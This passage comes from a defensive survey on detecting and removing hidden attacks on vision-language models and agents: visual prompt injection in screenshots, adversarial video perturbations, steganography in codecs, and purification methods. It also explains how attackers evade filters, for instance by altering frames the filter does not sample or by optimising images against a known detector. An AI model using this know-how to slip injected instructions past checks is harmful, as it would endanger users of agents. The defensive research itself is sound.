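A filter could use a second vision-language model to detect pictures that seem to spell out a command. This would cause false alarms, since an ordinary desktop screenshot contains icons that could be read as one, such as a bin, several documents and perhaps a printer. NVIDIA concludes that filtering inputs is not enough and recommends checking what the model is about to do. Such a check works the same way on a request to delete a file whether the request came from text, a puzzle or a computed perturbation with no readable content.

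### Showing people what the model receives

Trail of Bits recommends that systems always show users the picture the model receives, even in command-line tools. This takes little work and should work well against scaling attacks, because the hidden text has to be legible in the shrunken copy. It also works against transparency tricks, as long as the system flattens the preview so that the user's software cannot blend it with another background.

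The preview has to come from the last step before the encoder. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image while the model received a smaller one, which is arguably worse than no preview because it gives users false confidence. Developers may not know exactly how a commercial service changes an image after they send it, so the provider is best placed to supply an accurate preview.

Previewing the image the model receives does little to reveal faint text, which is just as faint there. Showing a second version with higher contrast would help. Neither version is likely to expose instructions written as picture puzzles, which are fully visible but look harmless.

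The bigger problem is that often nobody looks at the image. In both InkJect and GhostCommit, an agent opened the image on its own during a larger task. AI browsers that work from screenshots have the same problem. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Willison quotes a warning from the security team at Brave, a browser company, that a user who is signed in to a bank could lose money just by asking for a summary of a Reddit post. That user has not chosen any image to inspect, and an agent that takes a screenshot at every step would produce far more previews than anyone would check.

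For automated systems, it makes more sense to send the detector the exact copy the model receives and store that copy for investigators. It is probably more useful for people to review the model's proposed actions. Both Trail of Bits and NVIDIA recommend asking for confirmation before a model does anything sensitive, and most users can judge a request to email their calendar to a stranger more easily than they can spot pale grey letters on a white background.

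## Checking video across frames

A filter can run any of the earlier tests on each frame of a video. It can also compare a model's answers across neighboring frames. Frames a thirtieth of a second apart show almost the same scene, so the model should give almost the same answer for both. Detectors that use this idea did very well in 2019, but the models and attacks in those tests are now old. There appear to be no published detection rates for such checks on current video-language models, which take video and text together. These models also process only some of the frames, so a filter can easily check frames the model doesn't process.

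### What a video file contains

Besides pictures, a video file may contain audio and subtitle tracks, and metadata such as a title or description. If a system transcribes the audio or passes the subtitles to the model, an attacker can put an instruction there without changing any pixels. A filter can extract this text and check it like any other, but it has to read every track that the model's system reads, including subtitles in a language that no viewer selects.

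Storing 30 complete pictures per second would make the picture track too large, so compression software, called a codec, stores a full picture only from time to time and describes most other frames by reference to their neighbours. It divides each of these frames into small blocks and stores a motion vector for each block. The vector gives the place in another frame to copy from, such as 3 pixels left and 1 pixel up. The codec also stores a set of rounded numbers, called coefficients, that correct errors in the copy.

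The model receives only decoded frames. In *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) give 8, 16 or 32 frames per video as typical, however long the video is.

### Rebuilding a frame from earlier ones

The standard example of a temporal detector comes from Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *AdvIT*. It tests one frame at a time:

1. Estimate the optical flow between an earlier frame and the frame under test, meaning how far and in which direction each part of the picture has moved.
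2. Add a little random noise to the flow.
3. Move the earlier frame's pixels along the flow to build an imitation of the frame under test.
4. Repeat this for several earlier frames.
5. Run the model on the real frame and on each rebuilt one, and flag the real frame if the outputs disagree too much.

With Xₜ₋ᵢ for the frame i places earlier, F for the flow and α for the noise, each rebuilt frame is

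X̂ = warp(Xₜ₋ᵢ, F + α).

The reasoning is the same as for feature squeezing, except that the motion of the scene alters the input. The rebuilt frame contains none of the tested frame's pixels, and any perturbation in the earlier frame has moved out of alignment, but the scene is preserved.

The measure of agreement depends on the model's task. For a model that draws boxes around objects, AdvIT divides the area where two boxes overlap by the total area they cover. Suppose the model draws a box of 100 × 50 pixels around a car in the rebuilt frame, and the matching box in the real frame is 10 pixels to one side. The overlap is 4,500 pixels and the total area is 5,500, which gives a score of 0.82. If an attack has also stopped the model from detecting a pedestrian in the real frame, the pedestrian's box in the rebuilt frame has no match and scores 0, so the average drops to 0.41. This measure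 ignores labels, so it would miss an attack that left every box in place but changed a label from "tank" to "ambulance".

Xiao and colleagues report detection rates above 95% across four tasks, including object detection and action recognition. Their AUC results at different budgets, which also reflect false alarms, are more useful:

| Task | Earlier frames used | AUC at 2 levels | AUC at 16 levels | AUC at 32 levels |
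|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling every pixel | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Human pose | 1 | 98.4% | 97.9% | 96.3% |
| Object detection | 1 | 98.3% | 88.3% | 83.5% |
| Object detection | 5 | 99.9% | 97.9% | 95.2% |

Larger changes were harder to detect, the opposite of the pattern in the pixel tests. This is plausibly because a strong perturbation in an earlier frame partly carries over into the rebuilt one. Using five earlier frames recovered most of the lost detection performance.

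The detector can work even when the rebuilt frames are poor. When Xiao and colleagues added more noise to the flow, the average error in the rebuilt frames more than tripled, yet the detector still caught every attack on pixel labelling. Deliberate attacks on the motion estimate are a bigger worry, and *Adversarially Robust Video Perception by Seeing Motion* (2022) warns that strong attacks may subvert optical flow. In *Attacking Optical Flow* (2019), Ranjan, Janai and colleagues caused errors in estimators that use neural networks, the type AdvIT uses. Older, hand-designed methods resisted the same attacks, so an operator could reasonably choose one of those instead.

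### Simpler and later detectors

Other researchers tried to avoid motion estimation. *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency* (2019) compares the model's outputs on adjacent frames directly. In 2022, Thakur and Li, in *PAT*, compared pixels instead. For each frame, they subtract it from the average of its two neighbours:

D = (Xₜ₋₁ + Xₜ₊₁)/2 − Xₜ.

If a pixel of sky is 120 in all three frames, D is 0, but if an attacker raises it to 128 in the middle frame, D is −8. The subtraction removes most of the still background, and a small neural network then classifies what is left. Thakur and Li trained this network on clean differences and on differences with random noise added, so it needed no examples of real attacks.

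When an attack altered 9 frames in each 40-frame clip, a network trained on ordinary frames was right about 52% of the time, while one trained on the differences between each frame and its neighbours was right 84% of the time. The researchers flag a clip when the detector flags at least three of its frames, and this rule caught 92.9% of the attacked clips. It caught 88.3% when the attack altered every frame, and 80.7% on a second collection of videos showing hand gestures. The AUC on the 9-frame attack was 97.6%, about the same as the 97% they list for AdvIT.

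Later work has concentrated on driving. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) compares an object detector's output with its output half a second earlier. The attacks were visible patches, which are only loosely comparable with hidden changes. The check caught 95% of frames with large patches but only 52% with small ones. If half the test frames were clean, the published figures imply that it also wrongly flagged about a fifth of the clean frames. The check assumes that the first half-second of video is clean, which is risky for a file from a stranger. *AD²* (2026) proposes a classifier that checks agreement between overlapping cameras and between successive moments, but most incoming files have only one viewpoint.

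None of this shows how well a temporal check would protect a model that answers questions about a video. Such a model's answer may depend on dozens of frames together, so the output for one frame is less informative. A filter could instead compare the image encoder's outputs for real and rebuilt frames, which seems promising but needs testing.

### When the comparison misleads

In the sky example, an attacker who raises the pixel to 128 in all three frames brings D back to 0. A pattern that stays the same from frame to frame can cancel out in this way, but altering every frame is not enough to hide an attack, as Thakur and Li's 88.3% shows. Motion estimation has a related weakness. If a pattern moves with the object it covers, as a pattern printed on a real object does, the rebuilt frame contains the pattern too, and the model may give the same wrong answer for both frames.

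Attackers can also design their changes to account for how a video unfolds over time. *CAVALRY-V* (2025) presents an attack on video-language models and criticises earlier attacks for neglecting the links between frames. Another approach changes only the overall colour of each frame, which looks like flickering light. In *FlyTrap* (2025), a study of camera systems that follow a moving target, a consistency check flagged 2.8% of attacks that kept the target's apparent motion plausible. Earlier work had reported a 5% false-positive rate for that check, so it was less likely to flag these attacks than ordinary video.

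False alarms come mostly from real scene changes. A frame rebuilt from frames on the other side of a cut shows the wrong scene, and a news report with a cut every four seconds has 900 cuts an hour. Camera flashes, quick camera turns and low frame rates also cause false alarms.

A filter can detect cuts first and then compare frames only within each shot, rebuilding the first frame of a shot from the one after it. An attacker can evade this comparison by inserting a one-frame shot, which has no neighbours within the shot. Such a frame is suspicious in itself, so the filter should send it to the single-image tests instead of skipping it.

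### Payloads in compressed video

Steganography can hide information in the codec's own data, such as motion vectors. A program might change a vector from "3 pixels left" to "4 pixels left" to hide a bit. The codec then calculates new corrections for the slightly worse copy, so the decoded picture looks almost the same.

Changing a motion vector by one step leaves a trace because a codec normally picks a vector that gives a close match. Suppose the brightness differences between a block and its match add up to 410 for the original vector and 590 for the altered one. An analyst who tries the vectors one step away in each direction will find that the original fits better than the stored vector. This happens occasionally in clean video, since codecs take shortcuts in their search and sometimes accept a worse match that needs fewer bits. If it happens unusually often, someone may have altered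 the vectors. The normal rate varies with the codec and its settings, so this test, like tests on photographs, is less reliable on files from unfamiliar sources.

A program can also change the coefficients by 1, much as some tools do in JPEG files. The analyst can use the pair-counting test or a trained classifier, as with photographs. Predicted frames contain few nonzero coefficients, so there is less to count. An altered coefficient can also cause errors in every later frame that copies from that block, until the next full picture. These errors accumulate, which gives the analyst another clue.

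*System Steganalysis* (Sloan, 2018) examined publicly available tools for hiding data in video and detected each of them with high accuracy. Steganosaurus, which hides data in motion vectors, leaves a recognisable fingerprint in the file's header. Six other tools add the payload after the end of the video. OpenPuff alters flags (small settings) in an MP4 file's structure, and a test of the pixels would not detect this change. These results concern carelessly designed software from 2018 or earlier and are weak evidence about the best embedding methods, but they are a good reason to check the file's structure first, which takes very little computation.

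The model never receives this data, so a payload in it is mainly a sign that someone is moving information past the filter, as it is in photographs.

### When the filter and the model take different frames

Suppose a two-minute video at 30 frames a second has 3,600 frames, numbered from 0. A filter checks 120 of them, one per second (0, 30, 60 and so on). A model receives 32 evenly spaced frames, including the first and last (0, 116, 232, 348 and so on). Although the filter checks almost four times as many frames as the model receives, it checks only two of the model's 32 (0 and 2,670). An attacker who alters only the other 30 gets past the filter, however good its detector is.

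Choosing the filter's frames at random helps because the attacker can't predict which ones it will check. With 120 random frames, the filter has about a 66% chance of checking at least one altered frame when 32 are altered, but only a 3% chance if only one is altered. Altering one frame can be enough for an attack to succeed. Thakur and Li cite a 60% success rate for one such attack, although its target was an older action-recognition model.

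The filter can copy the model's sampling rule if that rule is fixed. Some newer systems choose frames by their relevance to the user's question, as Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?* If a filter for these systems runs before the user asks a question, the frames the model will receive haven't been chosen yet. The reliable solution is to run the detector on the exact frames the sampler has chosen.

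Thirty-two frames sampled evenly from a ten-minute video are about 19 seconds apart, and from an hour-long video almost two minutes apart, which is too far for a temporal check. Zhu and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested eleven methods of cleaning video on five video-language models. They inserted visible harmful clips that the models had failed to report, then measured how often each model noticed the clip after cleaning. VideoPure, the only method designed for video, estimates motion between adjacent frames. It helped in 3.4% of cases, against an average of 4.2% for the ten image methods. The researchers explain that the motion it estimated between sampled frames did not match any real movement.

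The same objection applies to AdvIT and PAT, although that experiment did not test detectors or hidden perturbations. A filter should therefore fetch the immediate neighbours of each sampled frame from the full video. With 32 sampled frames and one neighbour on each side, it would need at most 96 frames in total.

If the filter is a video-language model, it has the sampling gap too. Cao and colleagues point out that 16 frames from a two-minute video are about 8 seconds apart, so a 4-second clip can fit between them. When they replaced 4 seconds of ordinary videos with violent, criminal or pornographic footage, five models failed to mention it in 93% to 100% of cases on average. Sampling can't be the only cause, because a randomly placed 4-second clip would contain one of those 16 frames about half the time. The researchers also blame the compression of each frame inside the model and the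 language model's weak use of visual evidence. Because these models miss such plainly visible footage, they are a poor choice for finding changes that people cannot see.

### The cost of an hour of video

An hour of video at 30 frames a second has 108,000 frames. Vashagh and Razavi-Far timed their response-profile detector, published in October 2026, on a single A100, a processor common in data centres. They also timed a version that skips the altered copies of each image, and a simpler check on the distance from clean images:

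| Check | Images per second | Time for an hour of video |
|---|---|---|
| Full response profile | 34 | 53 minutes |
| Response profile without altered copies | 78 | 23 minutes |
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 163 | 11 minutes |

The full detector barely keeps up with one live stream, and an operator with a hundred streams would need about ninety such processors. The timings leave out data loading, so reading and decoding the video would add to them. But the researchers processed one image at a time, and larger batches would probably be faster. Leaving out the altered copies saves more than half the time, but in their main test it lowered the detection rate from 92.9% to 86.6% at a 5% false-positive rate.

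AdvIT took between 0.03 and 0.4 seconds, depending on the task. If those times are per frame, an hour of video would take between 54 minutes and 12 hours on 2019 hardware. The response-profile detector would take about three seconds to check only the 96 frames around the model's sample. Checking those frames is enough to protect the model, but a search for payloads still has to cover the whole file.

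False alarms can be a bigger problem than computing time. At 30 frames per second, a detector with a false-positive rate of 5% per frame would produce 5,400 flags in an hour of clean video, and one with a rate of 0.1% would produce 108. Wan and Yang's detector for CLIP had a measured false-positive rate of 0.027% on photographs. At that rate it would produce about 29 flags an hour, but it may not do as well on video frames.

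### Pooling evidence over frames

A filter can cut these alarms by judging a clip as a whole, as Thakur and Li do with their three-frame rule. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of clean frames. The benefit of requiring several flags in a 40-frame clip depends on whether its errors are independent:

| Flags required out of 40 | Clean clips flagged if errors are independent | Clean clips flagged if all 40 frames share the same error |
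|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 5% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 5% |
| 8 | 0.07% | 5% |

Pooling works best against attacks that cover many frames. If the detector's errors are independent, requiring eight flags per clip almost eliminates false alarms. If it catches 92.9% of attacked frames, a clip with every frame altered would still produce about 37 flags. A clip with only four altered frames would produce five or six, including false ones, so the filter would usually let it through.

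Real errors are closer to the last column. If a brick wall or a grainy night scene causes a false alarm in one frame, it will probably cause one in the next, because the two frames are almost the same picture. For n frames whose scores all have the same correlation ρ with one another, the average score is only as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent frames. With 40 frames and a correlation of 0.1, that is about eight. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about two. Frames from different shots are more nearly independent, so a filter gains more by checking one frame in each of 40 shots than 40 frames in one. It can also count repeated alarms in a shot as one. The operator should set the threshold on complete clean videos and measure false alarms per hour, since a rate measured on separate photographs doesn't account for this repetition.

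Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, pool evidence more formally. Their method compares a batch of inputs with a reference set of clean ones, using the values from a late layer of the model. It measures how widely the values spread and how much they vary when the inputs receive random noise. To set the threshold, it repeatedly shuffles the two sets together, splits them again at random and records how large a difference arises by chance. On small photographs, with a false-positive rate of about 5% per batch, the detection rate depended heavily on how much of the batch was hostile:

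| Share of attacked images | Detection rate, batch of 50 | Detection rate, batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 11.1% |

The researchers estimate that halving the share of attacked inputs roughly quadruples the data needed for the same detection rate. Enlarging the batch alone soon stops helping, because the fixed set of 100 clean reference images limits the comparison.

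The method also detected 81.5% of attacked video clips, with no false alarms. The test used only 65 clips from two categories, archery and applying eye make-up. Even if the researchers tested a clean version of every clip, seeing no false alarms would be consistent with an actual false-positive rate of up to 4.5%.

The shuffling step also assumes that inputs are independent, but the 40 frames of a clip are not. Frames of one archer resemble one another far more than frames from different videos do, so a clean clip can look unusual because it shows a single scene. Zhou and colleagues compared clips within the same category, which probably reduced this problem, but the category of a video sent to a filter is unknown. Shuffling whole clips instead of frames would account for the dependence but would require many more clean videos for comparison.

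## Removing hidden signals without detecting them

Every detector described so far misses some manipulated files and flags some clean ones. Sanitization avoids having to classify files by altering all of them to destroy any hidden signal while keeping the picture usable. It works well on fragile payloads, fairly well on many small perturbations, and poorly on readable text. It usually also removes some fine detail, because the filter cannot distinguish that detail from a hidden signal.

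### Why gateways clean every file

The steganalysis tests showed that detectors do worst on unfamiliar methods. *Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization for Diffusion Stegomalware Defense at Security Gateways* (Frants and Agaian, 2025) gives the example of image generators that build a picture directly from a secret message. Such a picture has no clean original for training a detector. But a cleaning step that scrambles an image's lowest bits works the same way whichever method was used to write them.

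In *Smudging the invisible ink*, a paper from the security vendor Glasswall, Morley rejects the idea of using steganalysis to choose which images to clean, because it takes a lot of computation and some hiding methods are designed to evade it. The drawback of cleaning everything is that it also alters harmless files. If one file in 10,000 is hostile, the gateway alters 9,999 harmless ones to deal with it.

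### Rebuilding the file

Content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) builds a new file from the permitted parts of the old one. The software identifies the file's true type, splits it into components and checks each against the format's rules and the operator's policy. For a photograph, the permitted parts might be just the dimensions and the pixels. The new file then omits comments, unknown header fields and any data after the end of the picture. Six of the video tools in Sloan's study append their payload to the end of the file, so rebuilding the file would remove the payload without needing to detect it. CDR can also extract images from an Office document, PDF or email, clean them and put them back.

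Rebuilding a file does not by itself remove a message hidden in the pixels. If the software decodes a PNG and writes the same pixels to a new PNG, every lowest bit survives. Images with a colour palette are a partial exception. The palette is a numbered list of up to 256 colours, and a sender can hide up to about 210 bytes in its order. Shuffling the list and renumbering the pixels to match destroys that message without changing the visible picture. A message hidden in the choice between colours of similar brightness can survive the shuffle, because the recipient can sort the list by brightness again.

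### Small changes to the pixels

The mildest way to clean pixels is to set the lowest bit of every pixel value to the same value. Glasswall tested this on 42 files, made from seven pictures in six formats. The technique defeated hiding methods that used the lowest bit and failed every time the hiding method avoided that bit. It also does very little to an adversarial perturbation that shifts pixel values by 8 levels.

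Stronger filters cause more damage to the image. In Morley's tests, replacing each pixel with the median of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood destroyed the messages but exceeded his limits on damage. A weighted average of the same neighbourhood stayed within the limits but left some messages intact in simple pictures. Converting the file to JPEG at quality 95 and back disrupted every method of hiding messages and stayed within the limits.

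These are a vendor's own results, and Morley set the limits by eye. He also counted a message as destroyed if the recovered phrase contained errors, but it might still be readable if the sender had added error-correcting data.

Adding random noise does not reliably remove hidden signals. In *SUDS*, Robinette, Wang and colleagues (2023) added noise of about 5 levels to images made with three hiding methods, and it removed the secret for only one of them. *Sanitizing Hidden Information with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports a similar test on colour images with stronger noise, about 20 levels. The noise again worked on only one of the three methods, but a different one.

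### What JPEG compression erases

A JPEG encoder describes each block of 8 × 8 pixels as a mixture of 64 patterns, from broad shading to fine detail. The amount of each pattern is its coefficient. The encoder divides each coefficient by a number called the quantization step and rounds the result, and the decoder multiplies it back:

decoded value = step × round(coefficient / step).

With a step of 10, hidden changes can have quite different fates:

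| Original coefficient | Coefficient after the hidden change | Original decodes to | Altered version decodes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 43 | 40 | 40 |
| 40 | 46 | 40 | 50 |
| 44 | 46 | 40 | 50 |

Rounding removes the change from 40 to 43 but turns the change of 6, from 40 to 46, into a change of 10. In the last row, a change of only 2 also grows to 10 because it crosses the rounding boundary at 45. Whether a change survives therefore depends on the coefficient's starting value as well as the size of the change.

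Steps are generally larger for fine detail. In the JPEG standard's example table for brightness, they range from 10 to 121. Compression therefore removes pixel-level noise more readily than broad, gentle changes. According to *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), recompression erases the raw pixel noise that people add to their photographs to block face recognition, so newer methods put the signal in frequency bands that survive. An attacker can also put a hidden signal in those bands.

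Recompression can also fail to remove a hidden signal from a file that is already a JPEG. Suppose a sender hides a bit by changing a coefficient from 40 to 50. Both values are multiples of 10, so compressing again with a quantization step of 10 preserves the difference. With a step of 25, both values round to 50 and the bit is lost. A gateway therefore needs coarser settings than the incoming file used.

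Frants and Agaian tested cleaning steps independently of the companies that sell these gateways. They hid messages in 64 generated images using Pulsar, a method with built-in error correction, and measured how often each step destroyed the message. The table gives visible damage as a standard score of perceptual difference, where 0 means the pictures are identical.

| Cleaning step | Messages destroyed | Visible damage | Time per image |
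|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 90 | 89% | 0.003 | 1.8 ms |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 100% | 0.013 | 1.7 ms |
| Shrink by an eighth and enlarge again | 59% | 0.065 | 2.0 ms |
| Light blur | 12.5% | 0.033 | 2.1 ms |
| Strong blur | 100% | 0.261 | 2.1 ms |
| The researchers' method, ADS | 98–100% | 0.002–0.005 | 83 ms |

About 11% of the messages survived JPEG compression at quality 90, although the milder quality 95 had disrupted everything in Glasswall's tests. Resizing damaged the picture far more than JPEG but destroyed fewer messages, so more visible damage did not reliably mean better cleaning. However, the hiding method was already fragile in this experiment, with about 29% of the bits coming back wrong even without cleaning.

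ADS adds a little noise, makes a small computed change intended to disrupt the recipient's decoder, and then removes the noise. That computed change is itself a kind of adversarial perturbation. Frants and Agaian measured how similar the pictures looked but not how an AI model responded to them, so an operator should test the model's response before using ADS on its inputs.

In the summary of *Mitigating Embedded Audio & Video Steganography with V2CDS*, the vendor Owl Cyber Defense promises to reduce hidden channels in video "to an acceptable risk level". Buyers differ in what risk they can accept, so they should ask what share of test payloads got through and how much quality the video lost.

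### Early cleaning with neural networks

SUDS, a 2023 method from Robinette and colleagues, compresses an image into 128 numbers and reconstructs it from them. Its network learns only from clean images, so it doesn't learn to preserve hidden messages. On images of handwritten digits, SUDS removed the messages hidden by all three hiding methods tested.

The researchers also used it to protect a digit classifier whose training data an attacker had poisoned. A digit hidden inside another picture determined the classifier's answer 93.3% of the time without cleaning and 0.6% of the time with it. Cleaning reduced accuracy on clean digits by less than one percentage point. Colour pictures came out noticeably worse, probably because 128 numbers can describe a digit but not a detailed photograph.

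DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, designed to remove perturbations, uses a diffusion model. This is an image generator that has learned to turn noise into pictures step by step. DiffPure first adds noise:

noisy image = √α × image + √(1 − α) × noise.

The value of α starts at 1 and falls as the noise increases. The diffusion model then removes the noise and fills in plausible detail. At the setting for ImageNet photographs, α is about 0.79 and the typical size of the noise is about 59 levels out of 255. The attacks in that test changed each value by at most 4 levels, far less than the noise, which still left large shapes recognisable. The noise must be strong enough to overwhelm the perturbation without destroying the content.

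With DiffPure, a standard classifier correctly labelled 40.9% of attacked photographs, compared with about 38% for the best similar model trained to resist attacks. Nie and colleagues acknowledged that the method was too slow for real-time use.

The cleaned picture also differs from the original. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that purification rarely reverses a perturbation and more often smooths out its effect. Smoothing is fine for recognising a dog, but riskier when an analyst needs to know whether a small mark was in the original photograph.

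In *Sanitizing Hidden Information with Diffusion Models*, diffusion also removed payloads hidden by all three methods and preserved colour pictures better than SUDS, but it took 101 milliseconds per tiny image, compared with 0.6 for SUDS. It also removed pictures hidden by a method built to survive JPEG, but the correlation between the recovered secret and the real one was 0.30, exactly the study's limit for success.

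### Tests on vision-language models

*Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced DiffCAP, which adds noise to an image in small steps. After each step, it compares the image encoder's output with the previous one, and it stops adding noise when the two are nearly the same. A diffusion model then removes the noise. DiffCAP took about 1.1 seconds per image, compared with 2.3 for DiffPure.

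For captions of everyday photographs, cleaning restored almost everything that the attack had destroyed. Questions about text in pictures were harder. These are the accuracies for LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023, with attacks of up to 4 levels:

| Cleaning step | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| A trained form of JPEG | 34.6% | 21.1% |
| DiffPure | 20.9% | 22.2% |
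| DiffCAP | 28.3% | 28.9% |

DiffPure made the model almost immune to the attack but reduced its correct answers on clean images by over 40%. If attacks are rare, the trained JPEG step may be the better choice, even though it protects less.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) tested methods for cleaning images before they reach Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model. The study attacked 126 photographs containing text, with changes of up to 8 levels, and scored each cleaning method on the worst of several attacks. The attacker knew the model but not the cleaning method.

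| Cleaning step | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 22.8% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 47.1% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 57.1% |
| DiffCAP | 60.6% |
| SSNI | 84.7% |
| Divide-and-Conquer | 87.6% |

SSNI and Divide-and-Conquer are diffusion purifiers. SSNI estimates how much noise each image needs, and Divide-and-Conquer adds more noise to the areas the model attends to most.

How the filter handles resolution greatly affects how much accuracy the model loses on clean images. The standard Divide-and-Conquer software first shrinks every image to 256 × 256 pixels, the size its diffusion model expects. On clean photographs with text, this lowered Qwen's accuracy by 35.7 percentage points. Cleaning the picture in overlapping tiles at full resolution reduced the loss to 10.8 points with four cleaned copies, and to 4.0 points with 20 copies and the most common answer taken. Each copy takes 1.4 seconds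 to make, so 20 copies take 28 seconds per photograph, plus 20 runs of the model.

Lin and colleagues also tested larger changes, up to 64 levels, on product photographs in a mock web shop. These changes were visible, but the attacker had designed them to survive compression and resizing. Divide-and-Conquer kept the model's accuracy at 85%. JPEG compression, colour-depth reduction to 3 bits and added noise left it at 40% or less, and reduced accuracy on clean pages by about as much as Divide-and-Conquer did. The test used only 60 pages, but the gap was similar on a second set of 273.

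Estimating where or how strongly to clean did not help on these pages. Divide-and-Conquer did about as well without its map of important areas. SSNI reached 57%, while a fixed amount of noise that degraded results on clean pages equally reached 75%. SSNI's estimate of the noise needed hardly changed when the researchers added broad, smooth perturbations, which look like ordinary picture content. The estimate is in effect a detector, so an attack that evades it also receives too little cleaning.

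Removing perturbations built to survive processing reduces model accuracy in other settings too. In *SteeringFrames* (2026), a light blur suppressed a fragile perturbation without reducing the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Removing the effect of a sturdier one required JPEG compression at quality 10, which lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 70% to 60%.

At DiffCAP's 1.1 seconds per image, cleaning an hour of video at 30 frames a second would take 33 hours, but cleaning only the 32 frames that a model receives would take about 35 seconds.

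### Instructions that survive cleaning

Compression is meant to keep whatever a viewer needs, including text, so it tends to preserve readable instructions. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tested this on instructions written into images. Strong JPEG compression reduced the attack's success rate from 47% to 21% in one setting, from 47% to 24% in another and from 85% to 65% in a third. The attackers had not prepared their images for compression, so it would probably be less effective against attackers who had.

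Resizing can also expose a model to a hidden signal, as it does in image-scaling attacks. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) created images whose instructions a model could not read at 512 × 512 pixels but could read after heavy shrinking. They found that generic cleaning steps gave little protection. The text checks described earlier should therefore cover the cleaned copy too.

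Some messages are part of the scene itself. *Blind Visible Watermark Removal with Morphological Dilation* (2025) describes a code in which a box appears in one of four places in the picture. Redrawing the image with a diffusion model leaves the box in place. To remove the message, the gateway would have to move the box, which would make the picture inaccurate.

### Lost detail, broken signatures and missing evidence

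The lost detail may be what the user needs. Suppose a vehicle in a satellite image occupies one pixel with a value of 200, and all the surrounding pixels are 120. A 3 × 3 median filter replaces it with 120, and the vehicle disappears. The filter could also erase a tiny bright speck that a doctor is looking for in a medical scan. Many scans store 4,096 levels of brightness, and converting them to an ordinary JPEG leaves 256. The tests above used everyday photographs, text and web pages, so they are weak evidence of how much detail a specialist would lose. An operator can use milder settings for specialist images, but then more hidden signals remain.

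Cleaning also breaks digital signatures. A signature normally covers the exact bytes of a file, so changing one bit makes it invalid, and the recipient can't tell cleaning from tampering. The gateway can check the sender's signature, clean the file and sign the new copy itself, but the recipient then has to trust the gateway, because the sender never signed the version that arrived.

The last drawback is that if a gateway cleans an image and deletes the original, nobody can find out later that someone tried an attack. The operator cannot identify the sender, warn others or look for similar files, and the attacker can keep trying unnoticed.

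Keeping the original in quarantine solves this, because the evidence is in its exact bytes. The gateway stores the untouched file where no model or ordinary program can open it. It also records the file's source, arrival time and cryptographic hash, a short code that reveals any later change. The model receives the clean copy at once, while slower detectors examine the original. They can also compare the model's answers to the two versions, as feature squeezing does, provided they run the model in isolation without access to tools. If researchers later publish a better detector, the operator can run it on the stored files. Analysts can also request the original when they need detail missing from the clean copy, which is a good reason to control access to the store.

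## When the attacker knows the detector

Most of the detection rates above come from tests in which the attacker ignored the detector. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for an image that both fools the model and gets a low detector score. When researchers have tested such attacks, detection rates have usually fallen sharply, and some have fallen to zero. The AUC of Vashagh and Razavi-Far's response-profile detector also fell sharply. Mathematical results explain part of this pattern, but none proves that every image filter must fail.

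### Why a fixed test flatters a detector

Suppose a photograph has 1,000 altered versions that would make a model misclassify a tank as an ambulance (real images have vastly more), and a detector flags 990 of them. An attack program that doesn't take the detector into account finds one of the 1,000 more or less at random, so a test with that program gives a detection rate of about 99%. An attacker who can check the detector's score picks one of the ten it misses, and the detection rate falls to zero.

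Attack programs also leave signs that a detector can easily catch. Some keep changing the picture after the model is already wrong, which leaves the model unusually confident. Others look for the smallest change that works, and stop so close to the point where the model's answer changes that a little random noise restores the right answer. But an image can fool the model without showing either sign.

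*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a 2018 paper on evaluating defences, requires an adaptive attack to be designed after the defence is completely specified. If the designer then changes the detector, the test has to start again.

A failed adaptive attack is weak evidence that a detector is robust. Attackers usually follow the gradient, which shows how the output would respond to a small change in each pixel. If a detector's score changes in sudden jumps, the gradient is useless and the attack fails, even though images that would evade the detector still exist. *Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends attacking each detector directly and reporting how often the attack succeeded, so that readers do not credit the detector when the attack was weak.

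### Ten detectors in 2017

In the classic demonstration, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten detectors from seven then-recent papers on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs, or both. They considered an attacker unaware of the detector, one with full access to it, and one who knew its design and training method but had neither the trained detector nor its exact training data.

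Six of the ten did much worse than their designers had reported even when the attacker was unaware of them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the original tests had. With full access, the attacker beat all ten. Four of them show the range:

| What the detector used | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker with full access |
|---|---|---|
| A second network trained on attacked images | Flagged 98% of attacks on digits; on photographs, a 70% detection rate cost 40% false positives | Evaded every time, with changes about 10% larger on digits |
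| Values inside the classifier | Flagged 81% of attacks on photographs, with 28% false positives | Evaded, with changes 34% larger |
| How densely clean images fill the surrounding space | Worked on digits but not on photographs | Evaded on digits, with changes 86% larger |
| Disagreement between randomized runs of the classifier | Flagged 75% of attacks on digits and 95% on photographs | Evaded 98% of the time, with changes about five times as large on photographs |

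Even at five times the size, the changes to the photographs were still invisible to people, but the larger changes to the digits were starting to show.

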